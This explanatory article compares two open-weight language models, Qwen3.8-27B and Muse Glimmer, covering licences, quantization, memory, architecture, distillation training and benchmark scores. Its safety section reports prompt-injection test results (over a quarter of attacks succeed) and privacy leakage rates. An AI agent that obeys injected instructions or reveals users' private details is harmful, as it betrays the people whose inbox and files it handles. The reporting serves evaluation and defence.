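# Qwen3.8-27B and Muse Glimmer: two open-weight AI models for home computers

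## The two releases and what it takes to run a model at home

Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B are large language models small enough to run on a good laptop or on a PC with a single consumer graphics card. Meta released Muse Glimmer on August 10, 2026, and the Chinese e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba released Qwen3.8-27B four days later. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output) and run the model on their own machine. Both accept images as well as text, and by default both write out reasoning before they answer. Their developers promote them for coding and for agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps, using tools such as a web search or a command line and acting on the results.

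Most people use a language model through an app, while the model runs in a data centre. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), a launch post from the site where developers share most open-weight models, gives privacy and lower costs as reasons to run one locally instead. A home computer has much less memory than a data centre and usually reads it more slowly, so a model for the home has to be small, and most owners still have to compress it.

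### Meta's break with open models, and its return

Meta launched its open-weight Llama family in February 2023. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Llama gave the company influence over the wider AI ecosystem, even while rivals earned more by selling access to closed models. Meta changed course in April 2026, when its new research division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, announced Muse Spark without releasing its weights. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described the model as a clean break from Llama, which had done only moderately well with users and in independent rankings. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, found Muse Spark ahead of competing models on some health and multimodal tests but behind in coding and agentic work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief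 executive, said at the time that the Muse family would include open models too.

Muse Glimmer was released first. Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark. It came out more than a year after Meta's last open model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Meta compared it with two open models of nearly the same size, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. On the day of the release, Meta also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market, within weeks.

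Alibaba was about to replace one of those two yardsticks. It had previewed a very large model, Qwen3.8-Max, at a conference in Shanghai and had sold access to it since August 2. On August 13 it published the model's weights, which total 2.4 trillion parameters. Qwen3.8-27B followed on the evening of August 14, as Wallstreetcn's *Alibaba Open-Sources Qwen3.8, Qwen Large Language Model Surpasses 3 Billion Global Downloads* (2026) reported that day. The programmer Simon Willison's post *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (2026), from Sunday, August 16, also calls it "Friday's big release". (The date August 17, which sometimes appears, comes from press coverage.) The model card, the documentation page that Alibaba's Qwen team published with the weights, already had a column for Muse Glimmer in its table of test scores.

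### Licences and motives

Both small models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard software licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute the work, including commercially, on light conditions. This was routine for Alibaba but a change for Meta. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, Willison (2026) welcomed it as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

Alibaba wrote its own licence for the Qwen3.8-Max weights, and *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, also from DeepLearning.AI, summarises the terms. Anyone whose use passes 100 million monthly active users or $20 million in monthly revenue must credit the model. A business that sells the model as a service, or sells a coding assistant built on it, needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million a year. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0* (2026) adds that the $50 million rule does not apply to internal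 use or to some single-purpose tools. The downloadable Max is also a reduced version of the one Alibaba sells and accepts only text, whereas the free Qwen3.8-27B has its full abilities, including vision.

Meta's stated reasons for releasing Muse Glimmer openly are political. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words published the same day as the model, Zuckerberg argues that open models empower individuals and prevent control of AI from concentrating in a few hands. He also wants American open models to be the best in the world, though he opposes restrictions on foreign ones, which include Qwen. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he said that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others raise. These reasons don't explain why Meta had closed Muse Spark four months earlier. The essay addresses that in half a sentence, which says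 roughly that open releases can resume now that the new lab is "up and running".

Journalists offer more commercial explanations for the move. Nolan suggests that Meta may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic, to reassure investors, and to win an argument for government support. The headline of Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) calls the company's AI strategy "struggling". These are inferences from timing, and no named source inside Meta confirms them. The timing does fit, though, because a company whose closed model trails its rivals' loses less by publishing the weights of a smaller one.

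Alibaba has said less about its reasons. In its model card, it cites "widespread community adoption" of earlier Qwen models, and it counts more than 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivative models. Commentators disagree about its other motives. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* emphasizes competition. Alibaba had kept its Max models closed since the line began in January 2025, while other Chinese labs, including Moonshot AI and Z.ai, took turns leading in open-weight models. On this account, the notable decision was to open the Max model, since Alibaba had been giving away the smaller ones all along.

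eWeek instead treats the free 27B model as a way to find customers. Developers build on it, outgrow it, move up to Max and then meet the $50 million threshold, so that "any truly successful enterprise eventually pays a toll". That goes too far on eWeek's own description of the licence, since a large company that uses Max internally owes nothing, and one that stays with the 27B model owes nothing at any size. The milder version is plausible enough. Qwen recommends its paid cloud service on the very page that offers the free download.

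### Parameters, tokens and experts

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each model has a fixed list of them, with about 248,000 entries for Qwen3.8-27B and 202,000 for Muse Glimmer. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next one.

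Models differ in how many of their parameters they use to process each token. Muse Glimmer and Qwen3.8-27B are dense models, which use all of them for every token. A mixture-of-experts model, such as Qwen3.8-Max, splits most of its parameters into many separate blocks, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few for each token. According to Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-Max, ten of the 512 routed experts in each expert layer process a given token, alongside one expert that always runs. About 95 billion of the model's 2.4 trillion parameters, or 4 percent, are active at a time.

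The mixture design reduces computation but not memory use. Any token may need any expert, so a computer has to keep all of them in memory to run the model at a practical speed. A dense model of 27 billion parameters is compact for what it can do, but it is slow for its size because it uses every parameter for every token.

### From 54 gigabytes to 17

Developers usually publish weights at 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter. The size of a model then follows from one multiplication:

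size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits each, Qwen3.8-27B's 27 billion parameters take up 27 billion × 16 ÷ 8 bytes, or 54 GB. No consumer graphics card has that much memory. Quantization shrinks the model by storing each parameter with fewer bits, but it loses some accuracy. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 13.5 GB.

The 4-bit file that Willison ran is nevertheless 17 GB, or about five bits per parameter. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so the common formats divide the weights into small blocks and store scaling factors with each block, which the software needs to turn the sixteen codes back into usable numbers. In Q4_K_M, the format Willison used, the scaling factors bring the size to about 4.5 bits per parameter. The rest of the difference comes from parts of the model that the people who make these files keep at higher precision,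 typically around six bits, because rounding does more damage there.

| | Parameters | At 16 bits | At exactly 4 bits | Actual 4-bit build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 13.5 GB | about 17 GB |
| Muse Glimmer, language part only | about 27.8 billion | 55.6 GB | 13.9 GB | 16.8 GB or 19.7 GB |

Muse Glimmer has two entries in the last column because Meta made two builds itself, a job many developers leave to volunteers. Meta's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF*, the model card for the compressed version, recommends the 16.8 GB file for graphics cards with 24 GB of memory and the 19.7 GB file, which keeps more precision, for cards with 32 GB. The part that handles images is a separate 1.4 GB file. Willison's copy of Muse Glimmer, from the desktop program LM Studio, was 18.16 GB, probably because it included both Meta's smaller build and the image file, which total about 18.2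 GB.

The same sum rules out the giant. At 4 bits Qwen3.8-Max would still take 1,200 GB.

### Fitting the file into memory

On a PC, the file should fit in VRAM, the memory on the graphics card, which the card's processor can read many times faster than the computer's main memory. Software can put part of a model in main memory, but it then runs much more slowly. Macs and some small desktops, such as Nvidia's DGX Spark, instead have unified memory, a single pool that the processor and the graphics unit share. These machines often have far more memory than any consumer graphics card. Willison used a MacBook Pro and a DGX Spark, each with 128 GB. He likes models of this size because even a 32 GB machine has room for other programs.

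A graphics card's memory has to hold more than the model's weights. Meta says its smaller build needs about 17 GB in total for text alone, 19 GB with images, and 20 GB with an optional drafter, a small companion model that speeds up text generation. The 20 GB setup leaves roughly 4 GB free on a 24 GB card.

Some of the free space goes to the context, which is all the text, images and earlier output that the model takes into account. Qwen3.8-27B natively accepts up to 262,144 tokens of context, and Meta lists 131,072 or more for Muse Glimmer. The software stores intermediate results for each token in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them, so the cache grows with the conversation. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, gives the cache's size as 64 KiB per token for Qwen3.6-27B, and the dimensions on Qwen's card work out to the same figure for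 Qwen3.8-27B. A full context would therefore take 262,144 × 64 KiB, or about 17 GB, which is about as much as the 4-bit build itself. Together they would not fit on a 32 GB card, so an owner who wants the whole context there has to compress the cache too.

Muse Glimmer needs less memory to extend its context. Raschka's figure is 52 KiB per token, and memory use grows even more slowly in long conversations because three quarters of the model's layers use only the last 2,048 tokens. Meta says that four separate contexts of 131,072 tokens take up "a few GB, not tens".

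Reasoning also uses up context. LM Studio's default context limit for Qwen3.8-27B was 8,192 tokens, and Willison found that the model used all of them thinking about mundane problems. The problem went away when he raised the limit to the maximum. Meta warns that when Muse Glimmer reaches the limit on a llama.cpp server, the user gets neither an answer nor an error message.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

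A model handles a request in two phases, which place different demands on the hardware. In the first, called prefill, the model reads the prompt. All the prompt's tokens are known in advance, so the chip can process many at once, and its calculation speed limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill accounts for most of the time to first token, the wait before anything appears on the screen.

In decode the model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory again. The calculation is light next to the fetching. What counts is memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read, and for a dense model this gives a simple ceiling:

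tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

With a 17 GB build, a machine that reads 500 GB per second can generate at most about 29 tokens per second if it reads all the weights for each token. Quantization makes the file smaller, so it fits into less memory and takes less time to read. Speculative decoding can exceed this speed limit. A lightweight mechanism guesses several tokens ahead and the full model checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. Muse Glimmer uses a drafter to make the guesses, while Qwen3.8-27B has a built-in component for this.

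Running a model requires an inference engine, the software that loads the file and runs the computation. Most home users have llama.cpp, either directly or inside a program such as LM Studio. It runs on ordinary PCs and Macs and reads a file format named GGUF. For heavy workloads, Qwen recommends vLLM and SGLang, which were built for servers with many users. An engine can run a model only after someone has written code for that model's design. The llama.cpp project added support for Muse Glimmer on August 10, the day it launched, and versions older than build b10353 cannot load the file. Hardware limits how fast a supported model can run, and the engine affects how close it gets to that limit. Qwen warns in its model card that speed varies "significantly across frameworks".

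### What the two companies have released since

The best-known open models to follow from both companies have been much larger. On August 26 Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Willison (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*, describes as an early preview of the architecture for the coming Qwen4. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 125 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active for each token. It therefore reads much less data from memory per token than Qwen3.8-27B and could run faster, but few home machines can hold it. The two compressed copies Willison tried were 72.5 GB and 78.9 GB, which can fit on a machine with enough unified memory but not on any single consumer graphics card.

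Meta did not open Muse Spark 1.2 until October 15, when it released the model as Muse Spark Open. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) lists 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active, and presents it as a desktop model for Apple's M5 Ultra Mac Studio. It is large for a desktop model. At 4 bits the weights alone take up about 408 GB, and the speed figure Apple supplied comes from four Macs working together, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta kept its newest and strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed.

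AiSeek counted Muse Spark Open as the second open model in the Muse series, so in mid-October Muse Glimmer was still the only one for an ordinary PC. In a November post included in *64 posts tagged “qwen”*, Willison described using Qwen3.8-27B on his laptop to read the raw weights of another neural network, repeating an experiment that researchers had first run on frontier models.

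## How the two models are built

Both models are transformers, the design behind nearly all large language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers and uses vectors of 5,120 numbers, while Muse Glimmer has 52 layers and uses vectors of 6,656 numbers. Each layer first mixes in information from earlier tokens. Then a feed-forward network, which is a few large matrix multiplications, processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward networks contain most of the parameters (about 20.7 billion of the 25.2 billion in Muse Glimmer's layers). The more interesting differences between the models are in how their layers use earlier tokens.

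Meta has explained its design much more fully than Alibaba has. The Qwen3.8-27B model card lists the model's dimensions but gives few reasons for them. Meta followed its own model card with a technical report, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), by Abtahizadeh, Aghamelu, Ahmed and colleagues. LLM Reference's catalogue page, *Muse Glimmer* (2026), dates the report to October 19, and a later copy is dated October 26.

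### Full attention and its growing cache

The usual way to mix in earlier tokens is full attention. From each token's vector, the layer computes three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

outputₜ = Σ wₜᵢ vᵢ, where wₜᵢ is proportional to exp(qₜ · kᵢ ÷ √d)

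Here i runs over all tokens up to the current one, t, and d is the length of a key. A token whose key closely matches the query gets a large weight, even if it appeared 100,000 tokens ago. The drawback is that the layer needs the keys and values of every token up to t, which the KV cache stores.

Both developers use full attention in only a quarter of the layers, and they chose different replacements for the rest.

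### Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.8-27B

Qwen arranges the 64 layers in 16 identical groups, each with three Gated DeltaNet layers followed by one layer of gated attention. A Gated DeltaNet layer stores no list of earlier keys and values. It has a square table of numbers, S, and changes the table with each new token. In the standard form of the method, this takes four steps:

1. The layer multiplies the whole table by a number α between 0 and 1, so that old content fades: S′ = α Sₜ₋₁.
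2. It looks up what the table currently returns for the new token's key: S′kₜ.
3. It subtracts this from the new token's value and uses the difference to correct the table: Sₜ = S′ + β (vₜ − S′kₜ) kₜᵀ.
4. It reads the updated table with the token's query to get the output: Sₜqₜ.

The α in step 1 is the "gate" in the name, and the correction in step 3 is the "delta". The layer computes α and β from each token, so during training it can learn which tokens to record and when to clear old material. If β is 0, the layer records nothing. If β is 1 and the key has length 1, looking up the same key after the update returns exactly the new value, because the correction has removed the old one. A memory that only added each new value to the table would return a mixture of the old and new values.

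Each table stays the same size whether the conversation has ten tokens or 200,000. It has 128 × 128 entries, and each DeltaNet layer has 48 such tables, one for each value head. (Heads are copies of the same mechanism that run side by side with different parameters.) The tables in all 48 DeltaNet layers hold about 37.7 million numbers in total, or 75 MB at 16 bits each.

A fixed-size table with keys of 128 numbers can store at most 128 associations without interference, and each entry beyond that disturbs some of the others. The 16 full-attention layers make up for this because they can still look up any earlier token exactly.

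Only those 16 layers have a cache that grows. Each has 24 query heads but only four key-value heads, so six queries share each stored key and value. The cache therefore takes 64 KiB per token (16 layers × 4 heads × 256 numbers × 2 for a key and a value × 2 bytes). If all 64 layers used the same full attention, it would take 256 KiB. The fixed tables take up as much space as the cache for about 1,150 tokens, so they add little to memory use in a long conversation.

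They matter more on a server with several users, because each conversation needs its own set. FriendliAI's *Qwen3.8 27B AWQ*, a page for a compressed copy of the model, warns that the limit on simultaneous requests also restricts the usable context. Its example configuration allows one request at a time, with the full context of 262,144 tokens.

A technique called YaRN can extend the model's context beyond its native length, up to a million tokens, by rescaling the signals that mark each token's position. Qwen advises using it only for long inputs, because the common open-source engines apply the same scaling to text of any length, which can make the model worse on short inputs.

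### Sliding windows in Muse Glimmer

The layers of Muse Glimmer that see only the last 2,048 tokens are sliding-window, or local, layers. They use ordinary attention but discard older keys and values as new ones arrive. Every fourth layer is global and sees the entire context. Hugging Face gives the pattern as three local layers and one global layer, repeated 13 times. (One table in *Muse Glimmer 30B* shows two local layers per global one, but the report's own text and the model card both have three, and 52 layers don't divide evenly into groups of three.)

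The layers that use fewer computing resources lose different information in each design. A local layer keeps an exact record of recent text and nothing older, while a DeltaNet layer keeps an approximate record that can reach back to the start of the text. Both models depend on their full-attention layers for exact recall over long distances.

Muse Glimmer's local layers also encode the order of the tokens. They use rotary position embedding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that comparing two tokens reflects the distance between them. The global layers have no position signal of their own and rely on position information from earlier local layers. According to *Muse Glimmer 30B*, this makes the context easier to extend. Raschka calls the native context length reasonable but perhaps "on the shorter end" for agents, since Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 accept twice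 as many tokens.

Muse Glimmer's cache is unusually small. Each layer has only two key-value heads for 32 query heads. After the first 2,048 tokens, only the 13 global layers add to the cache, so its growth falls from 52 KiB per token to 13 KiB, about a fifth of Qwen3.8-27B's rate. Meta tried to shrink the cache further with two versions of a simplified multi-head latent attention, which stores one compressed vector in place of separate keys and values. Meta dropped the idea because both versions did worse on long-context tests such as RULER.

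The gate in "gated attention" is a smaller refinement that both models have. The layer multiplies the result of attention by factors it computes from the current token, so it can scale down results that aren't useful.

### Why Meta chose a dense model

Many recent open models are mixtures of experts, and Meta tested that option before rejecting it. Abtahizadeh and colleagues compared a dense design with two mixtures, one using an eighth of its experts at a time and the other a sixteenth. All three had to fit in 32 GB of graphics memory. For each design, the team trained models of increasing size, measured how well they predicted text, and fitted a curve to the results. The dense design used training compute 2 to 2.5 times as efficiently as the mixtures.

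This is partly because of the memory limit. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation per token, so it can train on far more text in the same number of GPU-hours. Meta's plans had 2,800 or 6,000 training tokens per parameter for the mixtures and 550 for the dense design. But a model with a fixed number of parameters gains less and less from additional text, and a dense model uses all its parameters on every token.

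The comparison leaves out how fast the models answer, which matters to home users and would probably favour a mixture-of-experts design. Meta's result supports the claim that a dense design gives better quality in 32 GB of memory for a given training budget, but it doesn't establish that a dense design is best for a home computer.

### Images, video and drafting

Each model has a vision encoder, a separate network that converts an image into vectors the language model can process alongside text. Muse Glimmer uses Meta's existing Perception Encoder, which has about 1.8 billion parameters. The text decoder has 27.8 billion, for a total of 29.6 billion. The encoder cuts an image into patches of 14 × 14 pixels and later merges each block of four patches into one token, so an image of 448 × 448 pixels becomes 1,024 patches and then 256 tokens. Larger images can take up to 4,096 tokens each. Meta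 kept the encoder's parameters fixed throughout training and updated only the rest of the model.

Qwen does not give the size of its encoder, but it claims more video capability than Meta does, including support for footage about an hour long. For videos of that length, it recommends a setting that allows roughly 224,000 video tokens, which would fill most of the native context. Muse Glimmer can accept video as a series of frames, but Meta did not optimize it for this. Hugging Face's software samples two frames per second, up to a total of 96 spread evenly over the clip. For an hour-long video, the model would receive one frame every 37.5 seconds.

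Qwen3.8-27B's built-in component for speculative decoding uses multi-token prediction (MTP). In the model card, Qwen says only that it trained the component "with multiple steps", which presumably means training it to predict more than one token ahead. Muse Glimmer's drafter is a separate five-layer network in a 1.6 GB file, based on a method called DFlash. It uses the main model's internal vectors from five points in the stack and proposes up to 15 tokens at once. It picks each token independently, so its choice for the tenth doesn't depend on its choice for the ninth. Meta trained it on text generated by Muse Glimmer, since that is what it has to predict. Hugging Face found it particularly well suited to structured output such as code.

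| | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 27 billion | 29.6 billion, of which 1.8 billion for vision |
| Layers | 64 | 52 |
| Repeating group | 3 Gated DeltaNet, 1 full attention | 3 sliding-window, 1 full attention |
| Layers with a cache that keeps growing | 16 | 13 |
| Memory in the other layers | tables of fixed size | keys and values for the last 2,048 tokens |
| Query heads / key-value heads | 24 / 4 in attention layers | 32 / 2 |
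| Cache growth in a long context | 64 KiB per token | 13 KiB per token |
| Native context | 262,144 tokens | 131,072 tokens or more |
| Vision | images and video | images, and video as separate frames |
| Drafting | built-in MTP part | separate DFlash drafter |
| Reasoning effort | off, low, medium, xhigh (default) | low, medium, high (default), xhigh |
| Teacher model | not stated | Muse Spark, version not stated |

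### How Meta trained Muse Glimmer

The business-technology site Verdict reported at the launch that training had three stages: pre-training, mid-training and post-training. Muse Spark was involved in all three.

In ordinary pre-training, a model reads a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token, and learns from the token that actually came next. Meta used logit distillation instead, in which the small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to the tokens on its list. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

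p(i) = exp(zᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i. The student then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities are from the teacher's. *Muse Glimmer 30B* names this loss without printing a formula, but the standard form is:

loss = Σᵢ p_teacher(i) × log [p_teacher(i) ÷ p_student(i)]

Suppose that after "The cat sat on the", the teacher gives "mat" 50 percent, "floor" 30 percent and "sofa" 20 percent, while the student gives them 20, 30 and 50 percent. The loss is 0.5 × ln 2.5 + 0.3 × ln 1 + 0.2 × ln 0.4, or about 0.27, and it is zero only when the two sets of probabilities match. If the passage really continues with "mat", ordinary training would raise only the probability of "mat". The teacher's probabilities also show that "floor" is a good answer and how much better it is than "sofa", so the student gets more information from each token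 of text.

Meta recorded the outputs of the teacher, Muse Spark, while that model was still in pre-training. At each position, it saved only the 256 highest logits from a vocabulary of 202,048 tokens. This saves a lot of storage but distorts what the student learns about unlikely tokens, so Meta switched to the ordinary loss on the actual text for the last 5 percent of the student's pre-training. It then averaged the weights of the final checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with those of three earlier ones, which improved the model's predictions on all of Meta's test texts.

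Mid-training had two phases. Meta first added synthetic and specialized data, including worked reasoning. It then lengthened the context from about 32,000 tokens to about 128,000 and added long examples of agents at work. It used the ordinary loss here too, because it considered the teacher's probabilities less reliable on such material.

To make the agent examples, Meta generated fictional people, each with 10 to 14 contacts and weeks of emails, messages and calendar entries. An AI agent carried out tasks in these simulated lives, using imitations of common apps and the real web. Meta threw out runs in which the agent failed or made things up. If a successful run included a bad step, such as a faulty tool call, Meta left that step out of the training.

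Post-training began with fine-tuning on example answers, some written by people and some synthetic. Muse Spark, the teacher model, supplied many of them. Meta collected these from several of its reinforcement learning runs, selected those that had scored well, and removed any that revealed the teacher's identity.

Next came on-policy distillation, in which Muse Glimmer wrote its own answers and Muse Spark supplied its probabilities at each token. A model trained only on its teacher's text sees only good beginnings, so it doesn't learn how to continue after its own mistakes. When the teacher grades the model's own text, the model also learns how to recover. Abtahizadeh and colleagues report that this step consistently improved the results of the later reinforcement learning, but they give no figures for the gain.

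Meta trained Muse Glimmer with reinforcement learning, rewarding completed tasks and good reasoning. To create the four reasoning strengths, Meta had the model answer the same prompt several times and penalized long answers more heavily at the lower strengths. Even the lowest strength includes some reasoning, and Meta warns that users cannot switch it off. Qwen3.8-27B does let users switch reasoning off.

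Muse Glimmer's training data came from public sources, third parties and "Meta's products and services", and it ends on January 4, 2026. Qwen's card lists the training stages as "Pre-training & Post-training" and describes the model as building on the architecture of Qwen3.5. It doesn't give the data's sources, cutoff date or token counts, or indicate whether a larger model served as teacher.

### Which Muse Spark was the teacher?

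Meta has not said which version of Muse Spark was the teacher. Its report and model card call the teacher only "Muse Spark", and the safety report that Meta's report cites for it gives no version number either. The card mentions Muse Spark 1.0 only in its risk assessment, as a stronger model for comparison. The original Muse Spark of April 2026 seems most likely, and neither Meta's report nor the card contains evidence that the teacher was version 1.2.

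Muse Glimmer may not have been trained on the outputs of a single version of Muse Spark. The logits for pre-training came from Muse Spark while that model was still being trained, and the demonstrations for post-training came from various checkpoints of several training runs. Meta may never have offered any of these unfinished models to the public.

### Safety testing before release

Meta published a risk assessment on Muse Glimmer's model card. Meta's policy for severe risks, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, covers what the company calls "Frontier AI". Meta says Muse Glimmer falls outside that definition because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark, but that its Preparedness Team assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence". The team rated it "moderate or lower" in all three of the framework's risk areas: chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and loss of control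 over the model.

Only the chemical and biological rating is based on reported tests of Muse Glimmer. Meta inferred the other two because Muse Spark 1.0 is stronger and had received the same rating. According to Verdict, Meta said at the launch that it had evaluated Muse Glimmer under the framework and assessed it for open release "across all relevant categories", which suggests more testing than the card describes.

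The inference is sensible as far as ability goes, since a weaker model should be less help to an attacker. But Muse Spark 1.0 was closed, so Meta could monitor its users and cut them off. It can't do either with weights that people have downloaded. The card doesn't explain how much the earlier rating depended on those controls.

Meta ran six tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting in chemistry and biology, and compared Muse Glimmer's results with those of Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-27B and Kimi K3, a much larger open model from Moonshot AI. Muse Glimmer scored below Kimi K3 on all six, by 11 points on a virology test (37.0 percent against 48.0) but by less than 2 on questions about laboratory protocols (80.2 against 81.9). It came first among the three smaller models on two tests. Meta concluded that the release was "unlikely to materially enable new threats" because people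 could already download models about as capable, so one more adds little risk. That doesn't establish that any of these models is harmless. Meta also tested for the practical obstacles that real attackers face and reached the same rating, but the card gives no scores for those tests.

Agents pose more everyday risks, because an agent at home may have access to email and files. One risk is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. Meta trained Muse Glimmer to ignore such instructions by penalizing it whenever it followed one. Meta then tested the model on Siren AgentDojo, a set of 949 scenarios in which another AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, repeatedly refines its attack. A second benchmark, CIMemories, measures whether a model shares the personal details a task needs and withholds the rest.

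| | Muse Glimmer | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks (lower is better) | 28.4% | 25.6% | 40.3% |
| User's task completed despite an attack | 94.2% | 90.8% | 92.7% |
| Inappropriate details revealed (lower is better) | 26.4% | 12.1% | 53.4% |
| Necessary details shared | 64.8% | 53.0% | 66.9% |

Muse Glimmer is much more careful here than Qwen3.6-27B and somewhat less careful than Gemma, though Gemma also withholds more of what the task requires. More than a quarter of the attacks on Muse Glimmer still worked, which is a poor result for software with access to someone's inbox. The technical report adds a third test, PrivacyLens, in which the model writes an email or message after seeing private information. At the default reasoning strength, 49.2 percent of its helpful replies revealed at least one sensitive item.

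Meta also tested common uses, such as chatbots, with adversarial prompts, evaluating the model together with input and output filters. People who download the weights don't automatically get such filters, and the model card gives no figures for how often the model refuses harmful requests, with or without them. Meta recommends adding safeguards, including human confirmation before an agent does anything irreversible. The model card also reports no test of a copy fine-tuned to remove its refusals, although the licence allows modification and Hugging Face lists a single 80 GB data-centre GPU as enough for a light form of fine-tuning.

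The model card for Qwen3.8-27B has no safety section. It gives no risk rating, no results on prompt injection or privacy, and no account of testing for dangerous knowledge, though Alibaba may have done such tests without describing them there. The closest published figures are Meta's for Qwen3.6-27B. They are weak evidence of how Qwen3.8-27B would behave, because they come from a competitor and cover the previous model.

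## The developers' own benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. Meta and Alibaba each published a table of benchmark scores with their model. Qwen's model card lists scores for both models on eight tests, and Qwen3.8-27B leads on all eight.

| Test | What the model has to do | Qwen3.8-27B | Muse Glimmer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | complete technical jobs on a command line | 73.0 | 51.7 | 21.3 |
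| SWE-bench Pro | fix problems in real software projects | 61.7 | 51.2 | 10.5 |
| OSWorld-Verified | operate a desktop computer from screenshots | 84.3 | 65.9 | 18.4 |
| IFBench | follow exact instructions about wording | 79.5 | 77.0 | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | answer graduate-level science questions | 89.2 | 83.5 | 5.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | answer specialist questions in dozens of subjects | 30.8 | 22.0 | 8.8 |
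| CharXiv Reasoning | interpret charts from scientific papers | 83.7 | 78.8 | 4.9 |
| OmniDocBench 1.5 | extract text, tables and formulas from documents | 91.1 | 75.8 | 15.3 |

### What the main tests involve

Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration and security. The model works through an agent harness, a program that runs the model's commands on a computer and returns the output. The model uses that output to choose its next command, and continues until it reports that the task is finished. The lead of 21.3 points amounts to 19 tasks.

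In each of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, the model receives the code of a real project and a description of a problem, and it edits the files to fix the problem. Software tests that the model hasn't seen then check whether the fix works. SWE-bench Verified is an older set of 500 tasks of the same kind. In OSWorld-Verified, the model controls an Ubuntu Linux desktop by clicking and typing, and a script checks the state of the machine at the end.

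IFBench has 294 prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as where a word must appear or how often. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts checked that a web search wouldn't easily turn up the answers.

A score of 60 percent on only 89 tasks has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 89), or about 5 points, so a different selection of similar tasks could easily change the score by that much. Chance can't explain the gap on Terminal-Bench, but it could explain the gap on IFBench, which is about seven prompts.

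### Gains over Qwen3.6-27B, and the comparison with Claude

Alibaba's table also shows large improvements over Qwen3.6-27B, which has the same number of parameters. Scores rose from 13.3 to 42.2 on DeepSWE 1.1, another test of agentic coding, and from 63.9 to 84.3 on OSWorld-Verified. They rose by 9.6 points on Terminal-Bench and 8.2 on SWE-bench Pro. Scores on tests of knowledge and document reading rose much less, by 1.4 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.7 on OmniDocBench, though Qwen3.6-27B's scores on those tests left less room for improvement.

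Qwen's flagship model also improved on DeepSWE, with its model card listing 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max, up from 21.6 for Qwen3.7-Max. Something in the training of the whole generation seems to have made the models better at this kind of work. The improvement could reflect a general gain in ability or heavy practice on similar tasks, but Alibaba has published too little about the training to tell which.

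Some of the largest gains are on Alibaba's own tests. On one of them, the coding test QwenSWEBench, the score rose from 49.3 to 79.0. A developer knows what scores well on its own test and may train towards it, even unintentionally, so these results deserve less weight than those on public benchmarks.

The card also compares the model with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. Qwen3.8-27B is ahead on SWE-bench Pro (61.7 against 53.4), IFBench (79.5 against 62.5) and OSWorld-Verified (84.3 against 72.7). It is behind on Terminal-Bench (73.0 against 78.2), GPQA Diamond (89.2 against 91.3) and Humanity's Last Exam (30.8 against 40.0). The SWE-bench Pro scores are not directly comparable, because Qwen corrected faulty tasks before testing its own model but used the official score for Opus 4.6.

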